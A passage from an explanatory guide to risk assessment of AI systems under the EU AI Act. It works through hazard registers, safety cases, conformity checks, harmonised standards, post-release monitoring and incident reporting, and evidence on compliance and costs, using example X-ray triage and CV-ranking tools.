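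The people who run such websites have not agreed to a test and may not know one is under way. A test plan for an agent therefore needs its own risk assessment, with the same columns as the refund table: what the agent can reach, whom it could affect, what nobody could undo, and who can stop it. The provider of the refund agent could start with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. But an agent may behave differently in an artificial setting, so the provider will eventually need a limited trial with real requests. The provider could begin that trial by having a person carry out the actions the agent proposes, then grant the agent one permission at a time, starting with the actions that are easiest to undo.

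The law leaves some of this to the developer. Schnurr explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to stay in the laboratory but reached a live website doesn't fit clearly into either category. The Code is clearer because it calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risk during development too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

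## Recording the assessment, having it checked and keeping it current

OpenAI and Anthropic can answer the Commission's question about how they changed their risk assessments only if they kept dated versions. The provider of the X-ray tool also needs such a record, because staff leave, the supplier changes the model, and three years after release somebody may have to find out why the team accepted a tool that misses 15 bedside patients a year.

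### The documents and their readers

| Document | What it is for | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Fixes in advance who does what, the acceptability criteria and the dates of reviews | The provider's team |
| Risk management file | Holds, or points to, the hazard register, the estimates, the evidence for each control and the final decision | Internal and outside reviewers |
| Test reports | Give the method, data, software version and results of each test | Reviewers |
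| Technical documentation | Shows that the system meets the Act's requirements | Authorities and outside assessors |
| Instructions for use | Give the deployer the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight measures | The hospital |
| Monitoring plan | Sets out which data the provider will collect after release and what will make it act | The provider and authorities |
| Registration | Puts basic facts about the system in an EU database | The public |

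The AI Act requires providers to document their risk management system but does not prescribe a layout. It is more specific about the technical documentation, which Annex IV divides into nine parts: the system in general, how the provider developed and tested it, how people monitor and control it, why the performance measures suit it, the risk management system, later changes, the standards the provider followed, the signed declaration of conformity, and the monitoring plan. A device maker can combine these documents with those that device law already requires. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after release.

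The public sees much less. The provider of the CV-ranking tool must register it in a public database before release, and a city council that uses the tool must register too. The entry includes the intended purpose and the instructions for use, but not the hazard register, so a rejected applicant could learn that the tool exists but not which risks its provider considered acceptable. The X-ray tool doesn't go into this database because the duty covers only systems on the Annex III list.

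The same figure often appears in several documents, which makes errors likely. The 85 per cent sensitivity on bedside scans belongs in the test report, the hazard register, the technical documentation and the instructions. If the provider retests and updates only two of them, the hospital may be working from the old figure. *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, lists consistency and conciseness among the qualities of good documentation. The simplest way to achieve both is to keep each figure in one place and have the other documents refer to it.

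### One complete entry

The register has one entry for each hazard. Here is the entry for missed bedside scans, using the estimates from earlier sections. The reference numbers and the results of the waiting-limit test are new.

| Field | Entry H-07 |
|---|---|
| Version and owner | Tool version 2.3; head of clinical safety |
| Hazard | The model misses a collapsed lung on a bedside scan |
| Hazardous situation | The scan stays in the ordinary queue, and staff take the missing flag as reassurance |
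| Harm | Late treatment, leading to anything from a longer hospital stay to death (annex B splits the estimate by severity) |
| Probable cause | Few bedside images in the training data; air that gathers at the front of the chest when a patient lies flat |
| Estimate before control | P1: 15 misses in 50,000 scans a year, or 0.0003. P2: 14%. Harm: 2.1 patients a year |
| Evidence | Test report T-14: 9 of 60 missed, sensitivity 85%, interval 74–92%. Clinicians' estimate of P2: record E-3 |
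| Criterion | Group rule: these patients run no higher risk than the 4% they ran without the tool, even at the lower end of the interval |
| First evaluation | Not met: at the lower end, the risk is just over 4% |
| Controls | C-4: an alarm enforces a maximum wait for every scan. C-9: the instructions give the bedside sensitivity and warn that "unflagged" does not mean "healthy" |
| Test of C-4 | Report T-19: staff opened all 100 unflagged test scans, spread over days and nights, within the limit |
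| Residual risk | P1 unchanged, P2 down to 4%, harm 0.6 patients a year. Risk to a bedside patient with a collapsed lung: 1.0%, or 1.4% at the lower end |
| New hazard | Staff ignore frequent alarms: see H-21 |
| Open action | Retrain with more bedside scans; no benefit counted until tested |
| Decision | Accepted; name, date and reasons in record D-7 |

The entry includes no reduction in risk for the warning in the instructions, because nobody has tested whether it changes what staff do. The waiting limit worked in all 100 of the provider's tests, but by the rule of three, staff could still open as many as 3 per cent of scans late. If they did, and those patients faced the old 14 per cent risk, the yearly harm would rise only from 0.6 to about 0.65, so the decision does not depend on the limit working every time.

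### Following the trail

A reviewer can check the estimate of 15 misses a year by working backwards. Report T-14 should show 9 misses in 60 bedside scans, a rate of 15 per cent. Applying that rate to the hospital's 100 bedside cases a year gives 15 misses. The reviewer then checks that T-14 tested version 2.3, not an earlier one, and that the plan containing the group rule was written before the report.

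The next figure to check is the 14 per cent. Record E-3 should name the clinicians and give the question they answered and the range of their answers. In a weak file, tracing usually stops at this step, with an unsigned meeting note or a figure copied from another product.

The reviewer can also work forwards from control C-4 to the design requirement behind it, the test of that requirement, the page of the instructions that explains the alarm to hospitals, and the line in the monitoring plan about checking whether hospitals keep to the limit. The last link matters because the hospital, not the provider, has to answer the alarm. A reviewer who knows radiology would ask whether the 100 test scans included any from a night with one doctor on duty.

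The reviewer should also question the open action. Article 9 puts design changes first when they are technically feasible, so D-7 should record why the release did not wait for retraining. A reviewer can check an answer such as "The limit already protects these patients, and collecting enough scans takes a year", but not "Planned for a later version".

Reviewers can find gaps by tracing a few items from outside the register back to it. If the instructions warn about patients with pacemakers but no entry mentions them, either a lawyer added the warning as a precaution or somebody deleted a hazard from the register.

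### Safety cases and assessment catalogues

A register makes it easy to check one hazard at a time, but it leaves the reader to work out why all the entries together make the tool safe enough. A safety case, which makers of driverless cars also use, starts from that conclusion. Its author states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A small one for bedside patients might look like this:

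- **Claim:** patients with a collapsed lung who need a bedside scan run less risk from delay with the tool than without it.
  - Without the tool, delay harms 4 per cent of them. *Evidence: hospital records from before the tool.*
  - When the tool flags their scan, delay harms 0.5 per cent. *Evidence: reading times in a trial.*
  - When it misses them, the waiting limit keeps the risk at 4 per cent. *Evidence: report T-19 and the same hospital records.*
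  - It misses at most 26 in 100. *Evidence: report T-14, lower end of the interval.*

Together these give 0.74 × 0.5% + 0.26 × 4%, or about 1.4 per cent. Laying out the argument exposes a weakness that is easy to miss in the register. The hospital's 4 per cent is an average for all patients with a collapsed lung, and bedside patients tend to be sicker. But the comparison uses the same figure for both sides. If bedside patients' true risk were 8 per cent, both without the tool and when the tool missed them, the result would be about 2.5 per cent, and the claim would still hold.

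ETSI describes assurance cases, which include safety cases, as a way to document the reasoning behind other documents. This role seems right, because a safety case is only as good as the reports it refers to. One weakness is that an author who sets out to prove that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A useful precaution is to have someone other than the author write down, under each claim, what would make it false.

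An assessment catalogue gives the reviewer a structure that the provider did not devise. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is one such catalogue for developers and auditors. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. In each dimension, the assessor first considers how much protection the application needs. For each risk area within it, the assessor then analyses the risks, sets objectives, chooses criteria for meeting them, records the measures and reaches an overall judgement. Finally, the assessor considers the dimensions together, because a measure that helps in one may do harm in another.

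The catalogue sorts measures by whether they concern the data, the AI component, the surrounding software or operation. For the missed bedside scans, more bedside images would fall under data and the waiting alarm under surrounding software. An empty heading is at least a reason to ask whether a measure is missing. Poretschkin and colleagues also include "control of dynamics", meaning changes over time, as a risk area in several dimensions. A register written before release can easily leave this out. But the catalogue is more general than a register, and its German original dates from 2021, before the final AI Act.

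For the X-ray tool, the register should be the main record. A safety case is worth writing for the one or two claims that the release depends on, and the catalogue suits an outside auditor who is new to the product.

### Who checks

For most systems on the Annex III list, the provider checks its own compliance. Under the procedure in Annex VI, it verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation, and confirms that the design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to read the CV-ranking tool's documentation before employers start using the tool, though an authority can demand the documentation later.

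The main exception is biometrics. In the newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith explains that a *notified body* (an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for such work) examines and monitors the quality management system of biometric identification systems. Article 43 lets providers of most biometric systems choose the internal check instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Most of those standards are unfinished, so few if any providers can do so yet.

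The notified body that certifies the X-ray tool under device law will also have to consider the AI Act's requirements from August 2028.

An outside check can still fail if it only reviews documents. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had audited the company's quality system for years, but the company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the material. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test products unless they had evidence that something was wrong. EU medical device law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

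The equivalent for software would be to run the tool on scans that the provider has never seen. Annex VII of the AI Act, which covers outside assessment of biometric systems, requires a notified body to run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. A hospital could ask for a similar test before it buys the X-ray tool, and 60 of its own bedside scans showing a collapsed lung would match the size of the provider's sample.

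A provider that checks its own assessment can at least give the job to someone who did not write it and whose bonus does not depend on the release date. It could also pay an outside radiologist for two days to trace five entries. The check would still not be independent, because the provider chooses and pays the radiologist, but the radiologist would probably find the copied figures and missing records.

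### Where the standards stand

Providers can follow one finished European standard for high-risk systems, and it concerns the organisation more than the product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the publication of EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The standard covers topics such as governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. According to adamleonsmith, "quality" here means compliance with the Act.

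| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026; since published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In public enquiry during 2026; not finished |
| Others | Data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment | In development |

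A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. The presumption covers Article 17, on quality management. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore has a recognised way of organising its risk work, but no presumption that the risk work itself meets Article 9.

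The draft text of CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228 is dated May 2026. The German listing gives June for the English edition and October for the German and English edition, because national bodies issue their own editions. The committee now has to address the comments from the enquiry, so providers can use the draft as a guide, but it is likely to change.

The standards bodies have tried to speed up the work. ETUC reports that their Technical Board, which oversees the whole programme, adopted two decisions in autumn 2025 to support the AI committee. That October, the two organisations also agreed that a small group of experts could finish the most delayed drafts, and that a standard could go straight to publication after a favourable enquiry vote, without a separate final vote. This saves months but removes one chance for others to object. If the standards still come too late, the Commission can write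 its own *common specifications*, which would give the same presumption.

### The Ombudsman's request

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how these standards are drafted. It argued that the standards have legal effects on fundamental rights, yet a few large companies dominate the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committees' minutes and working papers to the public. The group had already asked the Commission for the affiliations, and the Commission had replied that it held no documents showing them.

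In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private, independent activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials follow the AI committee as observers without a vote, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks that it fits the Act and the original request. If the standard fits both, the Commission has no power to rewrite its technical content.

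In her 25 November 2026 decision in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission's review of the standards is meaningful and that the Commission was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made a series of suggestions.

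The suggestions are not binding and do not resolve the complaint's main point. A legal review can catch a clause that contradicts the Act, but it is less likely to reveal that a permissive but lawful clause came from a consultant whose client benefits from it. A good place to look for such clauses in prEN 18228 would be the guidance on what evidence may justify a provider's acceptability criteria, because the Act contains so little on that point.

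### Counting misses after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. For the X-ray tool, the most useful data are the collapsed lungs it failed to flag. A radiologist eventually reads every scan, so the hospital counts them by searching the finished reports for collapsed lungs and checking which scans had no flag.

It expects 25 a year, or 6.25 a quarter. Some quarters will bring three misses and others nine even if nothing has changed, so the provider has to decide in advance how many should trigger an investigation. If misses occur independently of one another, their number follows the *Poisson distribution*. The probability of exactly *k* misses when the expected number is λ is:

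*P*(*k*) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

Adding up the probabilities from the alarm level upwards gives the chance that the alarm sounds.

| Alarm at | False alarm in a normal quarter | Alarm if the miss rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 misses | 10% | 80% |
| 12 misses | 2.6% | 59% |
| 14 misses | 0.5% | 37% |

An alarm set at 12 misses a quarter would sound falsely about once every nine and a half years. If misses doubled, it would fail to sound in 41 per cent of quarters, but the chance of it failing four quarters in a row is about 3 per cent. If the supplier's new model lowered sensitivity to 85 per cent, misses would triple to about 19 a quarter, and the alarm would have a 96 per cent chance of sounding at the end of the first full quarter.

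Whether 12 is the right alarm level depends on how much harm a delay would cause. If misses doubled, there would be 6.25 more each quarter. These would harm about 0.6 more patients before the next count without the waiting limit, and about 0.25 with it. The waiting limit therefore makes it easier to justify the slower alarm that comes with a level of 12. A provider without such a safeguard should probably choose 10 and accept a false alarm every two or three years.

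All of this assumes that misses are found and recorded. Suppose a busy hospital records only half of them. A doubled miss rate would then produce 6.25 recorded misses a quarter, and the alarm would sound 2.6 per cent of the time, the same as if the miss rate were normal and every miss were recorded. The provider can check the recording by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of unflagged scans. This would also find collapsed lungs that both the tool and the first radiologist missed, which the count leaves out.

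If 100 similar hospitals use the tool, the provider expects 625 misses a quarter, with a typical chance variation of 25. A rise of one-fifth, or 125 misses, would be clear. But if the rate doubled at just one hospital, the total would rise by only about 6, so the provider needs an alarm for each hospital as well as one for the total. The hospital alarms will produce two or three false alarms every quarter, and the provider has to plan staff time to handle them.

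An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that sensitivity has fallen. The team first checks whether the hospital had more patients with a collapsed lung than usual or started using a new mobile machine, and whether the supplier changed the model. If more patients explain the count, the sensitivity is unchanged, though more people may still be coming to harm. Otherwise the team reopens entry H-07.

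### Serious incidents

Some events need to be reported before the next quarterly count. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a *serious incident* to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

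The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already has a reporting system with similar deadlines. So if a patient dies after an unflagged scan waited overnight, the X-ray provider reports the death under device law, within 10 days.

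The provider then has to investigate. Under the AI Act, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes until it has informed the authority. Under either law, it makes sense to save the software version, the scan and the logs before anyone repairs anything. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which is short for this purpose because an injury may take longer to come to light, and a provider that deletes logs after six months can't compare one winter with the next.

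The estimate in entry H-07 is 0.6 harmed bedside patients a year, or about one every 20 months, so a single case does not prove the estimate wrong, but it is a chance to test it. If the scan waited longer than the limit, the control failed, and the 4 per cent in the entry is no longer well supported. If staff opened the scan in time and the patient still came to harm, the limit may be too long.

Reporting is harder for the CV-ranking tool, because discrimination rarely happens on one identifiable day. Its provider might notice in March that the shortlisting rate for women is two-thirds of the rate for men, and learn in May that the type of job doesn't explain the gap. The provider could argue that the reporting period began in May, but a regulator might well choose March, especially if the provider did nothing in between. The monitoring plan should therefore specify how quickly the provider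 investigates such a gap and who decides when it has become a reportable incident.

### When to assess again

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. A modification is substantial if it is made after release and affects compliance with the requirements in a way the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider defined and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA accepts a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan.

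The risk assessment often needs updating even when the law requires no new conformity assessment.

| Change | What the X-ray provider should do |
|---|---|
| The supplier delivers a new model | Repeat the tests for every group before installing it, and decide whether the change is substantial |
| The provider wants to include infants | Start again from the description, since the intended purpose changes |
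| The provider adjusts the threshold within limits that it assessed in advance | Run the agreed tests and record the result |
| A hospital buys mobile machines that are not in the manual | Test images from the new machines, or have the tool mark them "not checked" |
| A hospital closes its night reading service | Reassess every entry that relies on the waiting limit |
| Rival tools become much better at reading bedside scans | Reconsider whether the remaining misses are still acceptable |
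| A screen changes colour | Record why no hazard is affected, after checking that the flag is still easy to see |

The provider's engineers would notice only some of these changes. The provider therefore needs contracts that require the supplier to announce new versions and hospitals to report new machines and changes in staffing. It also needs a named person to read those messages.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose six updates each lower the sensitivity on bedside scans by one percentage point. A test on 60 scans can't detect a difference that small, so each update passes when the team compares it with the previous version. After the sixth, the sensitivity is 79 per cent and the tool misses 21 bedside patients a year instead of 15. The provider should compare every new version with the one in the last full assessment, on the same scans, and add fresh scans from time to time so that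 the developers don't end up tuning the model to the test.

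## Whether assessments work, what they cost and how to make them practical

By the time the X-ray tool has a hazard register, a set of test reports and an alarm for each hospital, its provider has spent months on assessment. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on whether organisations carry out the assessments they are supposed to, whether the results change the product, and whether fewer people come to harm. There is a fair amount of evidence on the first question, some on the second and almost none on the third. Irigoyen and colleagues also find that current methods often haven't been broadly tested in real organisations.

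### How many assessments get done

Canada has required its Algorithmic Impact Assessment since April 2019. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that federal agencies had published 22 of them by August 2024, nearly half on systems at the immigration department. The government's first AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 federal bodies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86 per cent of these systems are for internal use. A compliance rate can't be calculated from these counts, because the requirement covers only systems that help to make administrative decisions, and there seems to be no published count of how many systems should have had an assessment.

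New York City's bias-audit law has the same problem. For a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Under 5 per cent of the employers had therefore posted an audit, but some of the others may not use automated hiring tools, and others may have concluded that the law doesn't cover theirs. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers have complete discretion to decide whether it does.

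In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This makes an employer that ignores the law completely harder to catch than one that publishes a poor audit.

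The most detailed evidence comes from Ontario, where a provincial agency approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which turn conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that five suppliers had not submitted the required security and privacy assessments, and 11 had not submitted any outside audit report or security certificate. All 20 had declared that they kept the necessary documents.

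Much less is known about data protection impact assessments, because organisations rarely publish them. Even a published report usually leaves out how the team reached its conclusions.

### Whether two assessors would agree

An assessment is of little use if its result depends mainly on who wrote it. No study appears to have measured how closely two teams agree when they do a full risk assessment of the same AI system, so the best evidence comes from related fields.

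The two hospital teams in Nada Shebl and colleagues' FMEA of antibiotic use each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 per cent were common to both lists, and the teams' priority scores differed markedly. One person's ratings can also change over time. Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 59 users of CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws, to rate flaws they had rated months earlier, and about two-thirds gave at least one different severity rating.

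AI assessments leave even more room for interpretation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules do not specify whether an auditor should examine only the hiring tool or the whole decision process. In the earlier example, the CV-ranking tool shortlisted women at two-thirds of the rate for men. Suppose recruiters then filled the 32 vacancies with 14 women and 18 men. With 400 applications from women and 600 from men, the hiring rates are 3.5 per cent for women and 3 per cent for men. An auditor of the tool would report that women were shortlisted at 0.67 times the rate for men, while an auditor of the whole process would report that men were hired at 0.86 times the rate for women.

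A provider can measure agreement itself, but the simple percentage is misleading. Suppose two assessors each judge 40 hazards of the X-ray tool. Both accept 28, both reject 4, and they disagree on 8, so they agree on 80 per cent. Each accepted 32 of the 40, so two people who accepted that share at random would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* expresses how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

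κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At least one of the two assessors rejects a hazard in 12 cases, but both reject the same hazard in only 4. These 12 cases determine what the provider has to fix, so the assessors should discuss the 8 they disagree on before anyone signs the decision.

### Whether the product changes

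Some assessments do change products. The mammography robot now waits for the patient to settle, and Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model. In November 2018 the Dutch government published a data protection assessment of Microsoft Office that identified eight high risks, many of them involving usage data that the software sent to Microsoft. Microsoft changed the software and its contract terms, and in July 2019 the government concluded that the newest desktop version no longer posed those eight risks. The Dutch state was buying for about 300,000 workstations and could have chosen another supplier, which probably mattered as much as the quality of the report. Somebody thought these cases worth publishing, so they do not show how often an assessment leads to a change.

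Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, studied an earlier step, whether completing a form changes what people think. They divided 38 students into small teams in an 80-minute class. Each team completed one of three official templates (Canada's, Microsoft's or one from the US government) for an imagined video chatbot. Afterwards, half of the students chose a different value as the most urgent to address. Half also changed how they rated their concern about generative AI, and 15 of those 19 had become more concerned.

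Every student completed a template, so the study cannot separate the effect of the form from that of discussing the product with classmates. But the wording of the forms seems to have influenced students' concerns. Five students who used Microsoft's template later named stereotyping among their main concerns, and nobody who used the other two did. Only the US template had a question about children, and several students who used it became concerned about them. Users may well overlook hazards that their template doesn't mention.

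When Ontario bought AI scribes, its test found errors that could not stop a purchase. The agency gave every supplier the same two simulated conversations to transcribe. The notes from 12 of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine systems invented information. The agency approved them because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. A supplier that scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security would lose only 93 points and could still score 437, well above the pass mark of 371.

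### Whether people are safer

No study seems to have compared harm from AI systems that had a full risk assessment with harm from similar systems that had none. Such a study would be hard to do. In the X-ray example, the main result of the assessment was the waiting limit, which reduces the number of patients harmed each year from 4.9 to 3.4. If one hospital had the limit and another did not, the expected difference of 1.5 would be smaller than the chance variation of about 2.9 (√(4.9 + 3.4)). With 50 hospitals in each group, the expected totals would be 245 and 170, and the difference of 75 would be more than three times the chance variation of about 20. The study is therefore possible for a product that 100 hospitals use, provided they record the harm, but few AI systems meet both conditions.

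Surgery shows why such a study matters. In 2009 researchers reported that the death rate had fallen from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in eight hospitals around the world after surgical teams began to use a safety checklist. Ontario later made a checklist compulsory. David Urbach and colleagues compared operations at 101 of its hospitals before and after the change, and found that the death rate had gone from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered and received training, whereas many of those in the second may only have added a form. AI risk assessment is now also moving from voluntary use to a legal requirement.

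Assessments can also leave out the harms that people complain about. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the Canadian immigration department's published assessment of a system that sorts visitor-visa applications with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasise safeguards and limited impacts. Applicants tried to work out from one another's cases how the department made its decisions, and long waits affected their lives in ways that the assessment barely covers. People who post on Reddit are not representative, and much of what they describe may have nothing to do with the algorithm. But a team that had read a few hundred such posts first would probably have added waiting to its list of harms.

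### What compliance costs

The main official cost estimates come from the European Commission's impact assessment of April 2021 and the consultants' study it drew on. They cover all the requirements for high-risk systems, not just risk management.

| Cost | Estimate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | Provider, for a system that costs about €170,000 |
| Checking compliance | €3,000–7,500 | Provider, for the same system |
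| Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year | Deployer |
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then about €71,000 a year | Provider, if it has none |

The consultants estimated how long each task would take and multiplied the time by a wage. On that basis, a company starting from nothing would spend about €29,000 per system on the requirements, or 17 per cent of the €170,000. The Commission's figure is much lower, mainly because it excludes work that a careful company would do anyway and counts human oversight as a cost to deployers. Excluding that work is reasonable if most companies are careful, but interviews by the EU's rights agency suggest that few assess risks to rights in any structured way.

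The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the higher figures in July 2021. It calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a smaller company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. The €400,000 is roughly the top estimate for setting up a quality management system and running it for a year. Researchers who had worked on the consultants' study replied that the 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that had met none of the requirements before. They were right about the arithmetic, but the think tank's calculation is still a fair warning for new companies, which often meet none of the requirements when they start.

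All these figures are forecasts for a draft law. They predate the fundamental rights impact assessment and the standards, and they are based on a share of high-risk systems that may be too low, judging by appliedAI's classification. Actual costs cannot be measured until the duties apply. For comparison, when the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it expected a data protection impact assessment to cost about €14,000 for a small project, €34,500 for a medium one and €149,000 for a large one.

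### A firm of ten people

If a firm of ten makes the CV-ranking tool and each employee costs it €80,000 a year, then even at the low estimate, setting up a new quality management system would cost as much as employing one person for 2.4 years, and running it would cost nearly as much as one employee every year. The same expense would be minor for a firm of 1,000. The number of customers also matters, since the €193,000 setup cost comes to €38,600 per customer if there are five but €386 if there are 500.

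The real burden should be smaller. The Act scales the quality management system to the provider's size and lets small companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The burden also depends on what the firm already does. A ten-person maker of X-ray software needs a quality management system under device law anyway, while the maker of a hiring tool usually has to build one from scratch. The Act therefore costs the most for firms that have had the least oversight, which is hard on them but probably right for job applicants.

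Small firms may also struggle to get an independent check, because in a firm of ten, whoever checks the assessment probably works closely with the person who wrote it. Two small firms could review each other's registers under a confidentiality agreement, as long as they do not compete. A firm can also save effort by concentrating on the three or four hazards that could seriously hurt someone and recording each of the others in one line. It should not cut back on tests, because even a long register does not protect people if there is no data behind it.

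### Doing less work without losing the substance

Many templates come from lawyers or standards experts, and the people who complete them struggle with the wording. Some students in Johnson and Heidari's study did not understand the legal terms, and others could not tell how the Canadian form turned their answers into points. Developers and compliance staff can help write a better template, and those who have done so want to use it during design as well as before release. When Lee and colleagues assessed 28 companies for an investors' project, they instead selected 42 of their 245 questions for a detailed assessment and adapted 5 to 10 to each company's circumstances for interviews.

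Makers of the same type of product can also share a list of hazards. Every chest X-ray tool must handle skin folds, chest drains and patients lying flat, so it makes little sense for each company to discover these hazards separately. If a team needs three hours to work out a hazard and one to check a shared entry, a list of 30 saves 60 hours. The team should spend some of that time looking for hazards at its own hospitals, because every company that uses a shared list inherits its omissions.

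Reusing an assessment across versions saves time if each entry in the hazard list names the parts of the system it depends on. For example, if 14 of the 40 entries for the X-ray tool depend on the model, the provider reopens only those when the supplier delivers a new model. Someone must still check whether the new model creates a hazard that is not on the list.

A council that buys the CV-ranking tool can reuse parts of its data protection assessment and the provider's safety file in its rights assessment. All three documents need the same description of the system, list of affected people and error rates by group. The conclusions have to stay separate, because strong encryption may resolve a privacy risk but doesn't help an applicant whom the tool ranks too low for taking a career break.

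*Regulatory sandboxes* under the AI Act let a provider develop and test its system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Access is normally free for small companies. A provider that follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to others. The authority's final report can support the later conformity assessment. The best-known evidence on sandboxes comes from finance, where Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that British firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering one. This suggests that investors value a regulator's attention, but it doesn't show that the products became safer.

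### Language models that propose hazards

Researchers have built several tools that use a language model to suggest what could go wrong. AHA!, described by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2023, starts from a short description of how somebody plans to use an AI system. It pairs each affected group with each common type of AI failure and turns each pair into a short, unfinished story. For the X-ray tool, one story might be about a night nurse and a missing flag. Crowd workers and a language model then complete the stories by describing the harm.

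The researchers examined 4,113 harms from five uses of AI. The crowd and the model together produced more varied examples than either did alone, so each missed kinds of harm that the other found. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI said in interviews that the tool had shown them harms and affected groups they would not have thought of. They disagreed on whether to use it at the start or only as a check at the end. Some also warned that it replaces the work of thinking up harms with that of reviewing them. At five minutes each, 200 suggestions take nearly 17 hours to review.

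Farsight, a tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, helps developers identify possible harms while they write instructions for a language model. It shows news reports of related AI incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. The team designed it with 10 people who build AI prototypes and tested it with 42. After using it, participants were better at identifying harms without help. This is encouraging because relying on a tool could have weakened that skill, but participants were tested immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

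RiskRAG (2025), by Pooja Rao and colleagues, drafts the risk section of a *model card*, the summary that developers publish with a model. The researchers found that only 14 per cent of existing cards mentioned risks, and that 96 per cent of those copied text from a small set of other cards. That means only about one card in 180 had original text on risks. RiskRAG retrieves relevant material from 450,000 cards and 600 real incidents and fits it to the intended use. In a first study, 50 developers preferred its reports to standard cards. In a second, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose a model for a particular task more carefully when they used the reports.

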